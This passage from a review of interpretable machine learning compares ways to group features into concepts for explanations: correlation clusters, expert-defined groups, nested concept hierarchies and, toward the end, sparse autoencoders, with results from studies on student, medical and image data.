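Features that move together may do so for different reasons or need different responses. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) found seven groups among 30 features of 395 school students. One group, which the researchers associate with motivation, contained absences, past failures, romantic relationships and the wish to go on to higher education. A school can try to reduce absences but can't undo past failures. Because of differences like this, some researchers prefer to group features by action.

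Defenders can reply that the data often cannot separate the features in a tight cluster, so separate scores would be falsely precise. This argument is persuasive when two features have a correlation of 0.95, because they share about 90 percent of their variation. But the lowest correlation among the six football skills is 0.67, and those two skills share only 45 percent. Many players will be good at one and poor at the other, and a group score is least informative about these players.

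A partial remedy is to list the group's features under its score. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) recommends showing group scores first when features are strongly correlated, with single features available as needed. Listing the features helps a reader notice an unusual case, but it brings back some of the length that grouping was meant to remove.

### Clusters without a name

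An algorithm returns a list of features, and a person has to work out what they have in common. Some groups are easy to name, such as the one for daily and weekly alcohol consumption in the school data. The name "motivation" is less convincing for a group that includes romantic relationships.

*SeqMaestro* doesn't need to name each cluster because it represents the cluster with the member that its models select most often. This works well for near-duplicates, but in a looser cluster it hides the other members, as the lasso does. Conversely, some features with an obvious common name are not correlated enough to merge. For example, each position in a nucleotide sequence has four yes-or-no features, one for each possible base. If the bases are equally common, any two of these features have a correlation of only −0.33, so *SeqMaestro* groups them by a separate rule.

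The football data contains a cluster that is meaningful but hard to recognise. Pękala and colleagues list goalkeeping skills and short passing among the highly correlated features, presumably because goalkeepers score high on the first and low on the second. The underlying factor is probably whether the player is a goalkeeper, which is obvious to anyone who knows football but is not named in any feature. To explain the predicted value of a single player, Pękala and colleagues first used familiar categories such as "movement" and "defending" instead of the correlation clusters.

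## The case for groups chosen by experts

People who read an explanation often already have suitable groups of features, like the familiar categories Pękala and colleagues used for a single footballer. Some researchers would use such groups as a general rule. They think a concept should match a distinction the user recognises and can act on, whether or not its features are correlated in the data.

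### The same-action rule

Swamy and colleagues' rule is to group two features if a user would respond in the same way to learning that either one mattered. The rule doesn't consider correlations, so it can group uncorrelated features and separate correlated ones.

For example, students who put many hours into a course probably spend more time on both its videos and its problems, so a clustering algorithm may merge these two features. A teacher would separate them, because a student who neglects the videos needs to go back to the lectures and one who neglects the problems needs to practise.

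An expert might also group features that clustering would keep apart, such as frequent pausing and frequent rewinding. If some students who find a lecture hard pause it to think and others replay the passage, the two features may be almost uncorrelated. A teacher would still group them because both call for a simpler explanation of the same material.

Real course data contains a milder example. Shirvani Boroujeni, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *How to quantify student's regularity?*, measured the study habits of 10,031 participants in an online programming course. Three of their measures show whether, from one week to the next, a student is active on the same days, spreads the work over the days in the same way, and spends the same number of hours on each day. Each pair of these measures has a correlation of 0.9. A fourth measure, which detects a repeating weekly cycle, has a correlation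 of only 0.57 with them, so a clustering that requires 0.7 would leave it out. But a teacher would probably give the same advice in response to a low value on any of the four, which is to set fixed study days.

The rule also makes the grouping depend on the user. Someone revising the course might want to keep pauses and rewinds separate, because long pauses could mean a slide has too much text, while rewinds could mean the lecturer spoke too fast.

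### Group Routing

Group Routing, the version of InterpretCC that switches whole groups on and off, builds the user's groups into the model. Each of the K groups has its own small neural network, and the prediction is a weighted sum of what these subnetworks return:

prediction = Σ G(x)ᵢ · fᵢ(features of group i), summed over i = 1 to K

Here x is the full set of features for one student, fᵢ is the subnetwork for group i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that a gating network assigns to that group for this student. The gating network takes all the features as input and uses the same noise and threshold as in Feature Gating, but it produces one value per group instead of one per feature. A group with zero weight drops out of the sum. All weights stay above zero during training so that every subnetwork can learn, and the model applies the hard cut-off only when it makes predictions after training.

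Suppose a model has three groups, and their subnetworks estimate a student's chance of failing as 0.8 for assessment, 0.5 for regularity and 0.9 for effort. With weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the prediction is 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. The explanation shows the teacher that the model used assessment and regularity, with more weight on assessment, and did not use effort.

This statement is reliable only if the groups do not overlap. If total clicks belonged to both "effort" and "regularity", the model could switch effort off and still use total clicks through regularity. For the rare feature that calls for two different actions, Swamy and colleagues suggest giving it its own group or merging the two groups it could belong to. Merging makes the concept coarser.

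Even when the groups don't overlap, users can't see the calculation inside each fᵢ, which can be any kind of model. In the example, a teacher can't tell whether the 0.8 for assessment came from slow progress between quiz attempts or from low marks.

The other is the gate, which, as in Feature Gating, takes as input even the features that it switches off. If a change in effort moved the weights on assessment and regularity from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the prediction would fall from 0.68 to 0.62, even though the weight on effort stayed at zero. So the model as a whole used effort, although its subnetworks did not.

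### Three groupings of the same student data

Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of grouping the click features. The first grouped features by the research paper they came from. The second used six patterns of learning (effort, consistency, regularity, proactivity, control and assessment) from *Identifying and Comparing Multi-dimensional Student Profiles Across Flipped Classrooms* (2022), a study of courses in which students prepare before class. GPT-4 produced the third. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

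| Course | Ordinary network, no groups | By research paper | By learning pattern | By GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 82.81 | 82.37 | 82.29 | 84.90 |
| Geomatics | 72.96 | 69.64 | 81.58 | 81.19 |
| Household water treatment | 73.93 | 78.34 | 72.34 | 75.12 |
| African cities | 74.90 | 69.88 | 72.08 | 70.98 |
| Average, as published | 76.65 | 75.56 | 77.57 | 78.05 |
| Average of the four rows | 76.15 | 75.06 | 77.07 | 78.05 |

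Three of the published averages are half a point higher than the course results imply, but correcting them doesn't change the order of the groupings. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 7.59 points, and no grouping was best in every course.

The clearest gain was in geomatics, where the learning patterns added 8.6 points. However, that course had only 452 students and the test set was a tenth of them, so the gain corresponds to about four students. The comparison may also involve different amounts of data, since the published list for the learning patterns contains 15 measures, while GPT-4 sorted 44 features.

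These results suggest that a teacher can choose among reasonable groupings without losing much accuracy on average, but they do not show which grouping is most useful. Grouping by research paper has the lowest average accuracy and also fits the same-action rule poorly. For example, the features from Shirvani Boroujeni and colleagues include both the regularity of study hours and the delay in watching lectures, but students would improve the first by keeping a fixed timetable and the second by starting earlier.

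Outside the online courses, grouping features raised accuracy most on the breast cancer data, from 89.70 percent for the ordinary network to 94.85 percent. Swamy and colleagues describe the three groups as three cell nuclei with ten measurements each. But the dataset has features such as "worst area" and "mean texture", which summarise all the nuclei in an image, so the groups were probably three kinds of summary statistic. If so, the grouping clearly raised accuracy even though a pathologist would be unlikely to choose it, and high accuracy is weak evidence that groups match expert knowledge.

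### Learning a concept from an expert's answers

Listing every feature in a group is hard when there are hundreds to consider. A psychiatrist can easily name "anxiety" as a concept and give one diagnosis code for it, but may not remember every drug and billing code that indicates it. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, developed a method that suggests the missing features one at a time.

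In their model, a concept is a list of features, and it is present if at least one feature on the list occurs in the patient's record. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then predicts the outcome from the concepts. Unlike a subnetwork in Group Routing, the list hides nothing, since a reader can see exactly which code made the concept present. The method builds the lists as follows:

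1. The expert starts each concept with one feature.
2. For every feature not yet considered for that concept, the algorithm calculates how accurate the model would be if the feature were added, and keeps the top 5 percent.
3. Among these, it proposes the one that the expert seems most likely to accept. It estimates this from how often the feature occurs in the same records as features that the expert has already accepted or refused.
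4. If the expert accepts, the feature joins the list and the algorithm refits the regression. If the expert refuses, the list stays the same, but the refusal affects later proposals.

Lage and Doshi-Velez use a toy example to show why the algorithm needs both accuracy and similarity. A concept consists of two pairs of features. The features within a pair are highly correlated (about 0.76, given how the researchers generated them), but the pairs are unrelated. Diabetes could look like this in hospital records, with one set of codes for type 1 patients and another for type 2. A correlation tree would not help, because two unrelated pairs have a distance of about 1 and would merge only when nearly everything else does.

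Suppose a concept contains two pairs, A1 with A2 and B1 with B2, and the expert starts the concept with A1. A different concept with the same effect on the outcome contains the pair C1 and C2.

- An algorithm that uses only similarity proposes A2, which is correct. It then has to guess, because B1, B2, C1 and C2 are all equally unlike A1.
- An algorithm that uses only accuracy proposes B1, which is correct. It then proposes C1 and C2, because they predict the outcome equally well, and the expert has to refuse both before it reaches B2.
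- The combined method also finds the B pair through its effect on accuracy. Once the expert refuses C1, however, it infers that C2 is a bad proposal too and moves on to B2.

With four proposals per concept, the combined method identified the concepts with 99.4 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent using accuracy alone and 89.2 percent using similarity alone.

The researchers also used two real datasets. One had word counts from reviews of 7,496 restaurants, and the task was to predict whether a restaurant had a good or bad rating. The other had the records of 9,802 patients with depression, and the task was to predict whether they would receive an antipsychotic drug within a year of their first antidepressant. The restaurant data had three concepts, such as "positive ambiance", and the patient data had four, such as "anxiety" and "addiction". Each concept received ten proposals. The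 table shows accuracy in percent, where "concepts" means agreement with definitions the researchers wrote in advance.

| Method | Restaurants: rating | Restaurants: concepts | Patients: drug | Patients: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or refusing features | 78.0 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 77.8 |
| Labelling individual cases | 75.3 | 61.2 | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| Topic model with user feedback | 81.1 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 64.8 |
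| Lasso-type regression on a few single features | 69.6 | – | 58.8 | – |
| Random forest on all features | 93.5 | – | 67.0 | – |

Answering questions about features recovered the intended concepts much better than the other two forms of feedback did. The concepts also predicted better than a similar number of single features, which favours groups over the short lists of features that the lasso produces. However, the concepts scored 15.5 points lower than a random forest on the restaurant data and 6.4 points lower on the patient data.

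A program, not an expert, played the user in these experiments. It accepted every feature on a list that Lage had compiled, with advice from a psychiatrist on the medical concepts. A real psychiatrist might hesitate, answer inconsistently, or accept a code that makes the concept worse. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that they do not know how accurately people would answer.

### Letting users divide a text

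The same question about grouping arises for text, since an explanation can score words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets the user choose the groups. The user starts from a standard division and then marks phrases to score separately. Segments cannot overlap, because it would be unclear which one to credit.

The tool removes random sets of segments, samples ten answers from the language model for each shortened text, and records how often the original answer recurs. A weighted regression on these results estimates a Shapley value for each segment.

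To check faithfulness, the tool then deletes the segments in order of importance and plots how quickly the answer changes. It also does the reverse, adding them to an empty text. The plots show changes against the percentage of words removed or added, because counting segments would favour large ones.

In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly declined to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Scoring whole sentences showed that the sentences about the restaurant's food and the customer's tastes mattered, but not whether the model had used the fact that steak tartare was the only dish. The user therefore separated phrases such as "only dish" from the rest of the sentence. These phrases received high scores, and the faithfulness score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The user needed finer segments only in the few places that decided the answer.

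In a test by Boyle and colleagues, ten people, six of whom had worked with machine learning, used the tool to explain answers in five kinds of task. Four machine learning specialists, who were not limited to one kind of task, then compared ten of these explanations with those from two automatic methods. They judged the human explanations most helpful in 64 percent of comparisons, against 28 and 8 percent for the automatic methods. The preference was strongest, at 75 percent, for questions that require combining several facts.

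This study is the most direct evidence that people choose better groups than algorithms do, but it comes from four raters and at most 40 choices. The specialists also knew about machine learning rather than the subjects of the texts, so the study provides little evidence about the value of a doctor's or teacher's knowledge. Boyle and colleagues add that their faithfulness score is partly circular, since both the explanation and the test work by removing text.

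### The work of making groups

Swamy and colleagues accept that Group Routing takes more human effort than Feature Gating. The effort is modest for 45 click features but much greater for the 989 codes in the psychiatric data.

Supporters reply that experts can correct a draft instead of starting from nothing. With Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, an expert who reviews ten proposals for each of four concepts gives at most 40 yes-or-no answers. When the researchers simulated a user who picked codes from the same lists unaided, some concepts needed about 50 codes to reach the same accuracy. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) goes further by assigning a penalty to each question, so that the system consults the expert only when the answer is likely to be worth it.

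Language models can also write the first draft. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) describes a system in which a language model translates abbreviated feature names into plain words and puts related measures from different time periods into one category. For *T-FIX* (2025), Havaldar, You and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 search the literature and draft lists of what specialists look for in seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis. Ten experts then edited the lists and left about 90 percent of the entries unchanged. This suggests the drafts were good, though experts may also be reluctant to rewrite a list that looks finished. The entries also stated medical or scientific knowledge, and a draft that gets the facts right could still group features badly.

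### Experts who disagree

Two experts may want different groups. In the evaluation of *MATCH* (2026), a system that tags scientific articles with concepts, two experts in each field judged whether the tags were relevant. Their agreement varied between fields and fell notably after the fifth tag in the ranking. *Agile Deliberation* (2025), which studied how people define concepts for sorting images, found that some participants had a more complex understanding of the same concept than others.

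One reply is that experts do not have to agree. Havaldar and colleagues designed their lists so that each user can swap entries in and out. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) presents a method that offers the expert several sets of concepts that all predict well. The method generates many candidate sets, discards the inaccurate ones, and repeatedly picks the set that differs most from those already chosen. In a test on artificial data, 20 proposals included six of the seven valid sets. The researchers did not test whether experts could choose well among the proposals.

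Different groupings are harmless when they only change how a finished model's prediction is explained. In Group Routing, however, the groups are part of the model, so two teachers with different groups would have different models. Those models could give different predictions about whether the same student will fail. A school would probably have to settle on one grouping for the prediction, even if each teacher could rearrange the explanation.

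Experts can also settle some disagreements by looking at difficult cases. The professional content moderators in *Agile Deliberation* often split a broad concept into simpler parts and then refined the definition with borderline images. Teachers could similarly consider a student who watches every lecture on time but never works ahead. If they would advise this student differently from one who watches lectures late, "Proactivity" should be split into two concepts.

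### Groups that predict poorly

A group can make sense to a teacher and still contain little information about who will pass. Swamy and colleagues concede that such groups may reduce accuracy. In the African cities course, all three groupings scored 2.8 to 5.0 points lower than the ordinary network, although these differences are within the variation between runs.

They reply that an accurate prediction is not worth having with a useless explanation. This is hard to accept in every case, because a wrong prediction can send help to a student who does not need it and miss one who does. A better reply is that the expert and the data can each rule out bad groups. Lage and Doshi-Velez's algorithm proposes only features that help the prediction, and the expert rejects those that do not fit the concept. In the restaurant data, adding words at random from the researchers' own lists never matched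 this method's accuracy, which suggests that some words fitted a concept but made the predictions less accurate.

### Plausible but lopsided drafts

Language models can draft groups that sound sensible but are too broad to use, such as GPT-4's group of 23 entries. They may also include too much. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists each reviewed 723 candidate latents from another language model. The reviewing model kept 286 and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. The model therefore found about three quarters of the latents the psychologists kept, but they had rejected nearly two thirds of its selection. The researchers now have a psychologist check the model's labels and refer uncertain cases to the panel.

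A second pass by a language model could catch some of these errors before an expert sees the draft. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses one prompt to form groups and another to review them. The review moves misplaced items but is not allowed to merge a specific group into a vaguer one, so "say school" cannot become "say place name". Irrelevant items stay ungrouped.

For the student data, the review could apply the same-action rule by asking, for each group, what a teacher would do if it turned out to matter. The review should then split "Interaction Patterns", because time on problems and playback speed call for different advice. A teacher would still need to check the answers, because a language model could invent a vague action, such as "encourage engagement", that seems to fit all 23 entries.

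## The case for nested concepts at several levels

A group as broad as "Interaction Patterns" could be a useful heading, even though it gives a teacher little to act on. The teacher could see six groups first, open this one to find separate entries for videos and problems, and then open "videos" to find pauses and rewinds. Supporters of nested concepts argue that readers can then choose a level of detail for each case, so nobody has to fix a single level in advance.

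The interviews and observations in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) support showing the coarse level first. Some users skipped long texts and read only the first sentence, and experts complained of explanations that present 30 plots at once. The paper recommends a short first layer that users can expand.

### Early methods for images

Most methods for building such levels come from image recognition, where a coarse concept may be a whole object and a fine one a texture. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which finds concepts of different sizes without human labels. It starts from about 50 images of one class, such as police vans:

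1. It cuts each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts of objects and textures.
2. It resizes each segment to the size of a full image and runs it through an image classifier.
3. It clusters the segments that produce similar activations inside the classifier and discards outliers. Each remaining cluster is a concept.
4. It scores each concept by how often the prediction for the class gets stronger when an image's activations move towards that concept.

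ACE found that the tyres and the police logo were important for police vans, but the asphalt was not. When thirty participants looked for the odd one out among six images, they were right 99 percent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 percent for hand-labelled ones. They agreed less when describing a concept in one word, with an average of 56 percent choosing the most common word or a synonym.

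ACE returns a single list of large and small concepts. Nothing in the list connects a tyre to the larger object it belongs to, so a reader can't expand a concept to see the smaller ones within it.

Fel, Picard and colleagues added this connection in 2023 with *CRAFT*. Their method relies on the way an image classifier gradually merges different-looking images of the same class, so that two concepts that are distinct in an early layer may be impossible to separate near the output. CRAFT takes the activations of many image crops at a late layer and approximates each as a sum of non-negative amounts of a few recurring patterns, which it treats as concepts. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops that show it most strongly and repeats the procedure on them at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

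Fel and colleagues tested the splitting step with 36 machine learning experts and 37 laypeople. In one task, participants picked the odd one out among five crops. In the other, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which cluster it fitted better.

| Result, in percent | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd one out, original concept | 70.2 | 61.1 |
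| Found the odd one out, sub-concept | 74.8 | 67.0 |
| Preferred the sub-concept's cluster | 76.1 | 75.0 |

The improvement in the first task was statistically significant only for laypeople. The preference in the second task was clear in both groups, but this was to be expected because a narrower cluster contains images that look more like the crop. Both tasks tested whether the sub-concepts were coherent, which matters less to a user than whether seeing a concept's sub-concepts helps to explain a prediction.

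### Splitting a concept the model has already learned

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, start with coarse labels from people, such as "contains vegetables", and let an algorithm find the finer ones. Their method builds on the concept embedding model, a relative of the concept bottleneck model that represents each concept with a vector (here, a list of 16 numbers) instead of a single number. It computes one vector for the concept being present and one for it being absent, and mixes them according to the predicted probability p that the concept is present:

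concept vector = p · (vector for present) + (1 − p) · (vector for absent)

The vector can contain more than the label. A model that learns to recognise recipes has a reason to keep track of which vegetables are in a picture, even if its labels state only whether there are any. Concept Splitting tries to recover this extra detail:

1. Train a concept embedding model with the coarse labels.
2. Collect its vectors for one concept, and separate the images in which the model finds the concept present from those in which it finds it absent.
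3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each set of vectors. Each latent it finds is a candidate sub-concept, and every image that activates the latent gets a label for it.
4. Look at the images that activate the latent most strongly and decide what it means, for example "contains onions".
5. Train a second model, a Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model (HiCEM), on the coarse labels and the new ones.

The HiCEM computes the sub-concepts from their parent concept's vector, then uses them to calculate the parent's probability. In one test dataset, each example shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the model must predict their sum. The coarse labels record only whether each digit is greater than three. The sub-concepts should be 4, 5 and 6 when the coarse concept is present, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 when it is absent. If the most likely digit among 4, 5 and 6 has a probability of 0.9 and the most likely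 among 0 to 3 has 0.2, the HiCEM averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so the probability of "greater than three" is 0.85.

Hill and colleagues compared the discovered sub-concepts with known sub-concepts withheld from training. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that an image with the sub-concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 is chance). The control is a HiCEM that had no labels for sub-concepts. The last four columns show percent accuracy on the main task.

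| Task | Sub-concepts: control | Sub-concepts: HiCEM | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Concept embedding | HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 94 | 23 | 92 | 92 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 89 | 78 | 89 | 87 |
| Bird species | 0.81 | 0.85 | 80 | 65 | 76 | 74 |
| Animal species | 0.73 | 0.88 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Recipes from kitchen images | 0.75 | 0.88 | 67 | 66 | 66 | 65 |
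| ImageNet objects | – | – | 77 | 77 | 79 | 78 |

The concept bottleneck model's 23 percent accuracy on the digits shows how much information coarse concepts can leave out. Even given the correct label for whether each digit was greater than three, a model could predict the sum correctly in only 13 of 49 cases, or 27 percent, if all digits were equally common. The concept embedding model reaches 92 percent because its vectors contain information beyond the two labels, which researchers call information leakage. A reader who sees only two probabilities can't tell what else the model used. Sub-concepts add some of that information to the explanation.

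The hierarchy itself may reduce accuracy. Hill and colleagues also trained an ordinary concept embedding model on both levels of labels, with no links between parent and child concepts. On the bird dataset, it recognised sub-concepts as well as the HiCEM did (0.85) and identified the species correctly 79 percent of the time, 5 points more than the HiCEM. On the other datasets, the two models were within a point of each other.

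The ROC-AUC results cover only successful discoveries. The researchers evaluated a latent and included it in the HiCEM only if it matched one of the withheld concepts with a score above 0.7. Each autoencoder had 12,288 latents. An expert without a list of known sub-concepts would have to sort through the candidates by hand, and Hill and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may find no meaningful concepts.

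### Do people recognise the sub-concepts?

ImageNet has no such list of sub-concepts, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, to check the sub-concepts' names. A program had named each sub-concept by choosing the best-fitting word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Participants judged whether the name was an example of the parent concept, and whether an image with that label showed the named thing.

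Participants judged 67.9 percent of the names to be related to the parent, compared with 4.0 percent of random words. They confirmed 54.8 percent of the image labels, compared with 0.9 percent for random images.

The 67.9 percent includes the 7.3 percent of answers in which participants said the two names meant the same thing. Such a sub-concept may be related to its parent, but it would tell the reader nothing new. The remaining 60.6 percent is a better estimate of how often splitting a concept gave a finer one.

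The image test used an easy comparison, because random ImageNet pictures rarely show the concept being tested. A harder comparison would use other images with the same parent concept, such as pictures of carrots for the sub-concept "onions". Participants also rejected 38.7 percent of the labels, which could mean that the latents were incoherent or just that the program had named them poorly.

### Correcting a sub-concept

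Nested concepts let an expert correct a prediction at whichever level they are sure about. In a HiCEM, someone who can see vegetables but can't identify them can still correct "contains vegetables". Corrections to the coarse concepts worked as well as in the original model. Corrections to sub-concepts usually improved accuracy on the main task, although some had no effect or slightly reduced it. For birds and kitchens, these corrections helped more in the HiCEM than in the model with both levels but no links between them. This is the best evidence that the links are useful, and it partly makes up for the lower accuracy on birds.

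However, the rule for these corrections has a flaw. If the expert rejects a sub-concept, the HiCEM sets its probability to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the expert confirms one, the HiCEM sets its probability to one, marks the parent as present, and sets the probabilities of the parent's other sub-concepts to zero.

Deleting the other concepts in a group when an expert confirms one makes sense for digits, since a digit can't be both 4 and 5, but a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots. The risotto in the kitchen dataset has onions and a random selection of vegetables. If these include carrots, confirming the onions would delete the carrots, and then confirming the carrots would delete the onions, so the expert could never record both. In a fruit salad of bananas and apples, confirming the bananas would delete the apples, leaving the same fruit as in banana bread. Other ingredients,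 such as flour and butter, can still distinguish the two recipes, which may be why corrections helped in the kitchen images anyway.

The rule would suit another version of Concept Splitting that Hill and colleagues tested, which replaces the sparse autoencoder with clustering and gives each image exactly one sub-concept. The autoencoder can give an image several sub-concepts at once, and so can the HiCEM when it makes an uncorrected prediction. A simple fix would be to ask experts which sub-concepts exclude each other and delete only those.

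*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extended the method to three levels, such as fruit, apple and red apple. The new model joins the vectors of all the sub-concepts before compressing them into the parent's vector, so onions and carrots stay separate until then. On a new version of the kitchen data, the model recognised varieties of ingredients almost as well as the ingredients themselves, with ROC-AUCs of 0.79 and 0.80. Some corrections reduced accuracy, particularly in the kitchen images, and the researchers suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause.

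### Leaving room for concepts without labels

Two other designs from 2026 build the levels differently. In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues reserve part of a network's internal representation for each coarse concept. Their method first "whitens" the activations of one layer, making them uncorrelated and equally spread out, and then rotates them until each axis matches one concept. Earlier versions of concept whitening left many axes unlabeled, and these could respond to any mixture of things.

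In the new version, a coarse concept such as "beak" has several axes. Some have labels, such as "hooked beak", and at least one is unlabelled. When a training image has only the label "beak", the method strengthens whichever beak axis already responds most to the image. An annotator who recognises a beak but not its type can therefore still contribute.

To test the free axes, Barton and colleagues labelled black, green, red and white napes (the backs of birds' necks) by colour, but labelled blue ones only as "nape". The images that most strongly activated the free axis were mainly of birds with blue napes. However, the labelled axis for green napes also responded to birds in front of green leaves.

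The axes separated 36 bird sub-concepts better than a concept bottleneck model did, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.77. Knowing the coarse concept also helped, raising the average from 0.62 to 0.87 when each sub-concept was compared only with others of the same parent. (The 0.62 is hard to reconcile with the 0.82, because Barton and colleagues describe both as comparing each sub-concept with all the others.) Most losses in accuracy on the main task were below 2 percent, and none reached 5 percent.

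As with Concept Splitting, people have to supply the coarse concepts. They also have to decide in advance how many free axes each concept gets. The bird images also needed annotations showing where each body part is.

### Do the levels agree?

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, place concepts and images in a hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits a hierarchy, whose branches multiply in a similar way. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards. General concepts are near the centre and have wide cones, while specific ones are further out and have narrow cones. An image activates a concept according to

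activation = max(0, η − φ/ω)

where φ is the angle between the image and the direction of the cone, ω is half the cone's width, and η sets how strict the test is. Suppose η is 1.5. If "building" has ω = 60° and an image is at an angle of 30°, the activation is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If "school" has ω = 30° and the image is at 50° to it, φ/ω is 1.67 and the activation is 0. The explanation would list "building" but not "school".

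Uyterlinde and colleagues measure hierarchical consistency, the share of active child concepts whose parent is also active. If "school" is active in 100 images and "building" is active in 84 of them, the consistency is 0.84. They compared their model on scene images and ImageNet with a flat model that had a similar number of active concepts. A lower η is stricter.

| η | Scenes: flat | Scenes: hyperbolic | ImageNet: flat | ImageNet: hyperbolic |
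|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The hyperbolic model did better at every setting, but Uyterlinde and colleagues overstate the result when they call its activations consistent "by construction". At the strictest setting for scenes, 83 percent of active children had an inactive parent. This would be a serious problem for a display that starts with coarse concepts, because a reader would have no reason to open "building" and would never find "school". The display could avoid this by showing a parent whenever one of its children is active.

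A HiCEM links the levels more directly, but its predictions can also contradict each other. If the most likely sub-concept of "present" has a probability of 0.6 and the most likely sub-concept of "absent" has 0.8, the parent's probability is only 0.4, even though the parent must be present whenever the first sub-concept is.

The hyperbolic model also passes corrections down the hierarchy. When a user switches off "animal", the model switches off "dog" and every other concept inside the "animal" cone. In a flat model, "dog" would stay active. Such corrections fixed 19 percent more wrong predictions in the hyperbolic model than in the flat one. Uyterlinde and colleagues note that the approach suits bird species less well, because features such as a spotted wing do not form a hierarchy of general and specific terms.

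### More levels, more to read

One objection to nested concepts is that extra levels give people more to read and correct. Hill and colleagues leave the effect of finer corrections on cognitive load to future work.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its model first explains why an image shows a dog and then why it shows a Tibetan mastiff. Fifty people rated explanations of 35 images on a scale from 1 to 5. The two-level explanations scored 3.39 for helping them understand the classification and 3.38 for accuracy, while those of a single-level model scored 2.85 and 2.84. People therefore seem to like a second level, at least when it is short. But the two-level model also classified ImageNet images more accurately (75.5 percent compared with 72.0), which may have improved its ratings. The study also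 didn't ask people how much effort the explanations took.

Xie and colleagues chose to stop at two levels. A higher level such as "animal" would depend on vague properties like being alive, which are hard to see in a picture, and an intermediate one such as "canine" would add an unfamiliar term that largely overlaps with "dog". This suggests that a level is worth adding only if it gives the reader a new distinction.

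Nesting can also reduce the number of concepts a prediction uses. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) arranges the possible answers in a tree and gives each branching point its own concepts. To recognise a cat, the model might use fur texture to choose "animal" over "vehicle", and then whiskers to choose "cat" over "dog". Only the concepts along this path affect the answer. With ten kinds of object, the model used about 7 concepts per prediction and was right 91.6 percent of the time, while two flat models used about 57 and were right 90.9 and 91.2 percent of the time.

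For 200 bird species, however, a path still contained about 109 concepts, more than three times the proposed limit of 32 per explanation. Wang and Paschke trained these models without a penalty on the number of concepts, so a shorter list may be possible. Deeper trees were also less accurate when the total number of concepts stayed the same, because each branching point used fewer concepts and errors accumulated along the path. If each of three choices is right 95 percent of the time, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time.

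A reader who opens only the groups they need may not have much more to read. With GPT-4's six groups, a teacher who opens "Study Patterns" sees 11 entries in total, and one who opens "Interaction Patterns" sees 29, compared with the original 45 features. Knowing which group to open is harder. When good and bad habits in a group cancel out, its score is close to zero and the teacher will probably skip it. Users who read only the first sentence will also stay at the top level, so the coarse concepts have to be good enough on their own. A display could at least flag any group whose members have large effects in opposite directions.

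## The case for concepts learned from the model itself

Most nested designs still start from a named concept, such as "contains vegetables", and Hill and colleagues' Concept Splitting looks for finer concepts inside it. Other researchers start without named concepts. They argue that an explanation should use the units a model already has, even if nobody would have thought of them. On this view, the model determines the right granularity, and researchers have to find it.

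The argument is most appealing for language models, which have no list of named measurements to sort. Experts can also list only the concepts they think of, and few people would think of rivers for a sentence about a highway. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports a case in which Google's Gemma-2-2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The text did not mention water, but latents for rivers and streams were active, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

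*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. This makes a model's neurons hard to use as concepts, though they are the obvious units to try. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must spread each concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these overlapping concepts.

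### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers x that a model computes at one point for one token (a word or part of a word). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it with three formulas:

1. The encoder computes f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), which gives an activation for every latent in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these to zero and allows no negative ones.
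2. The decoder computes x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activations.
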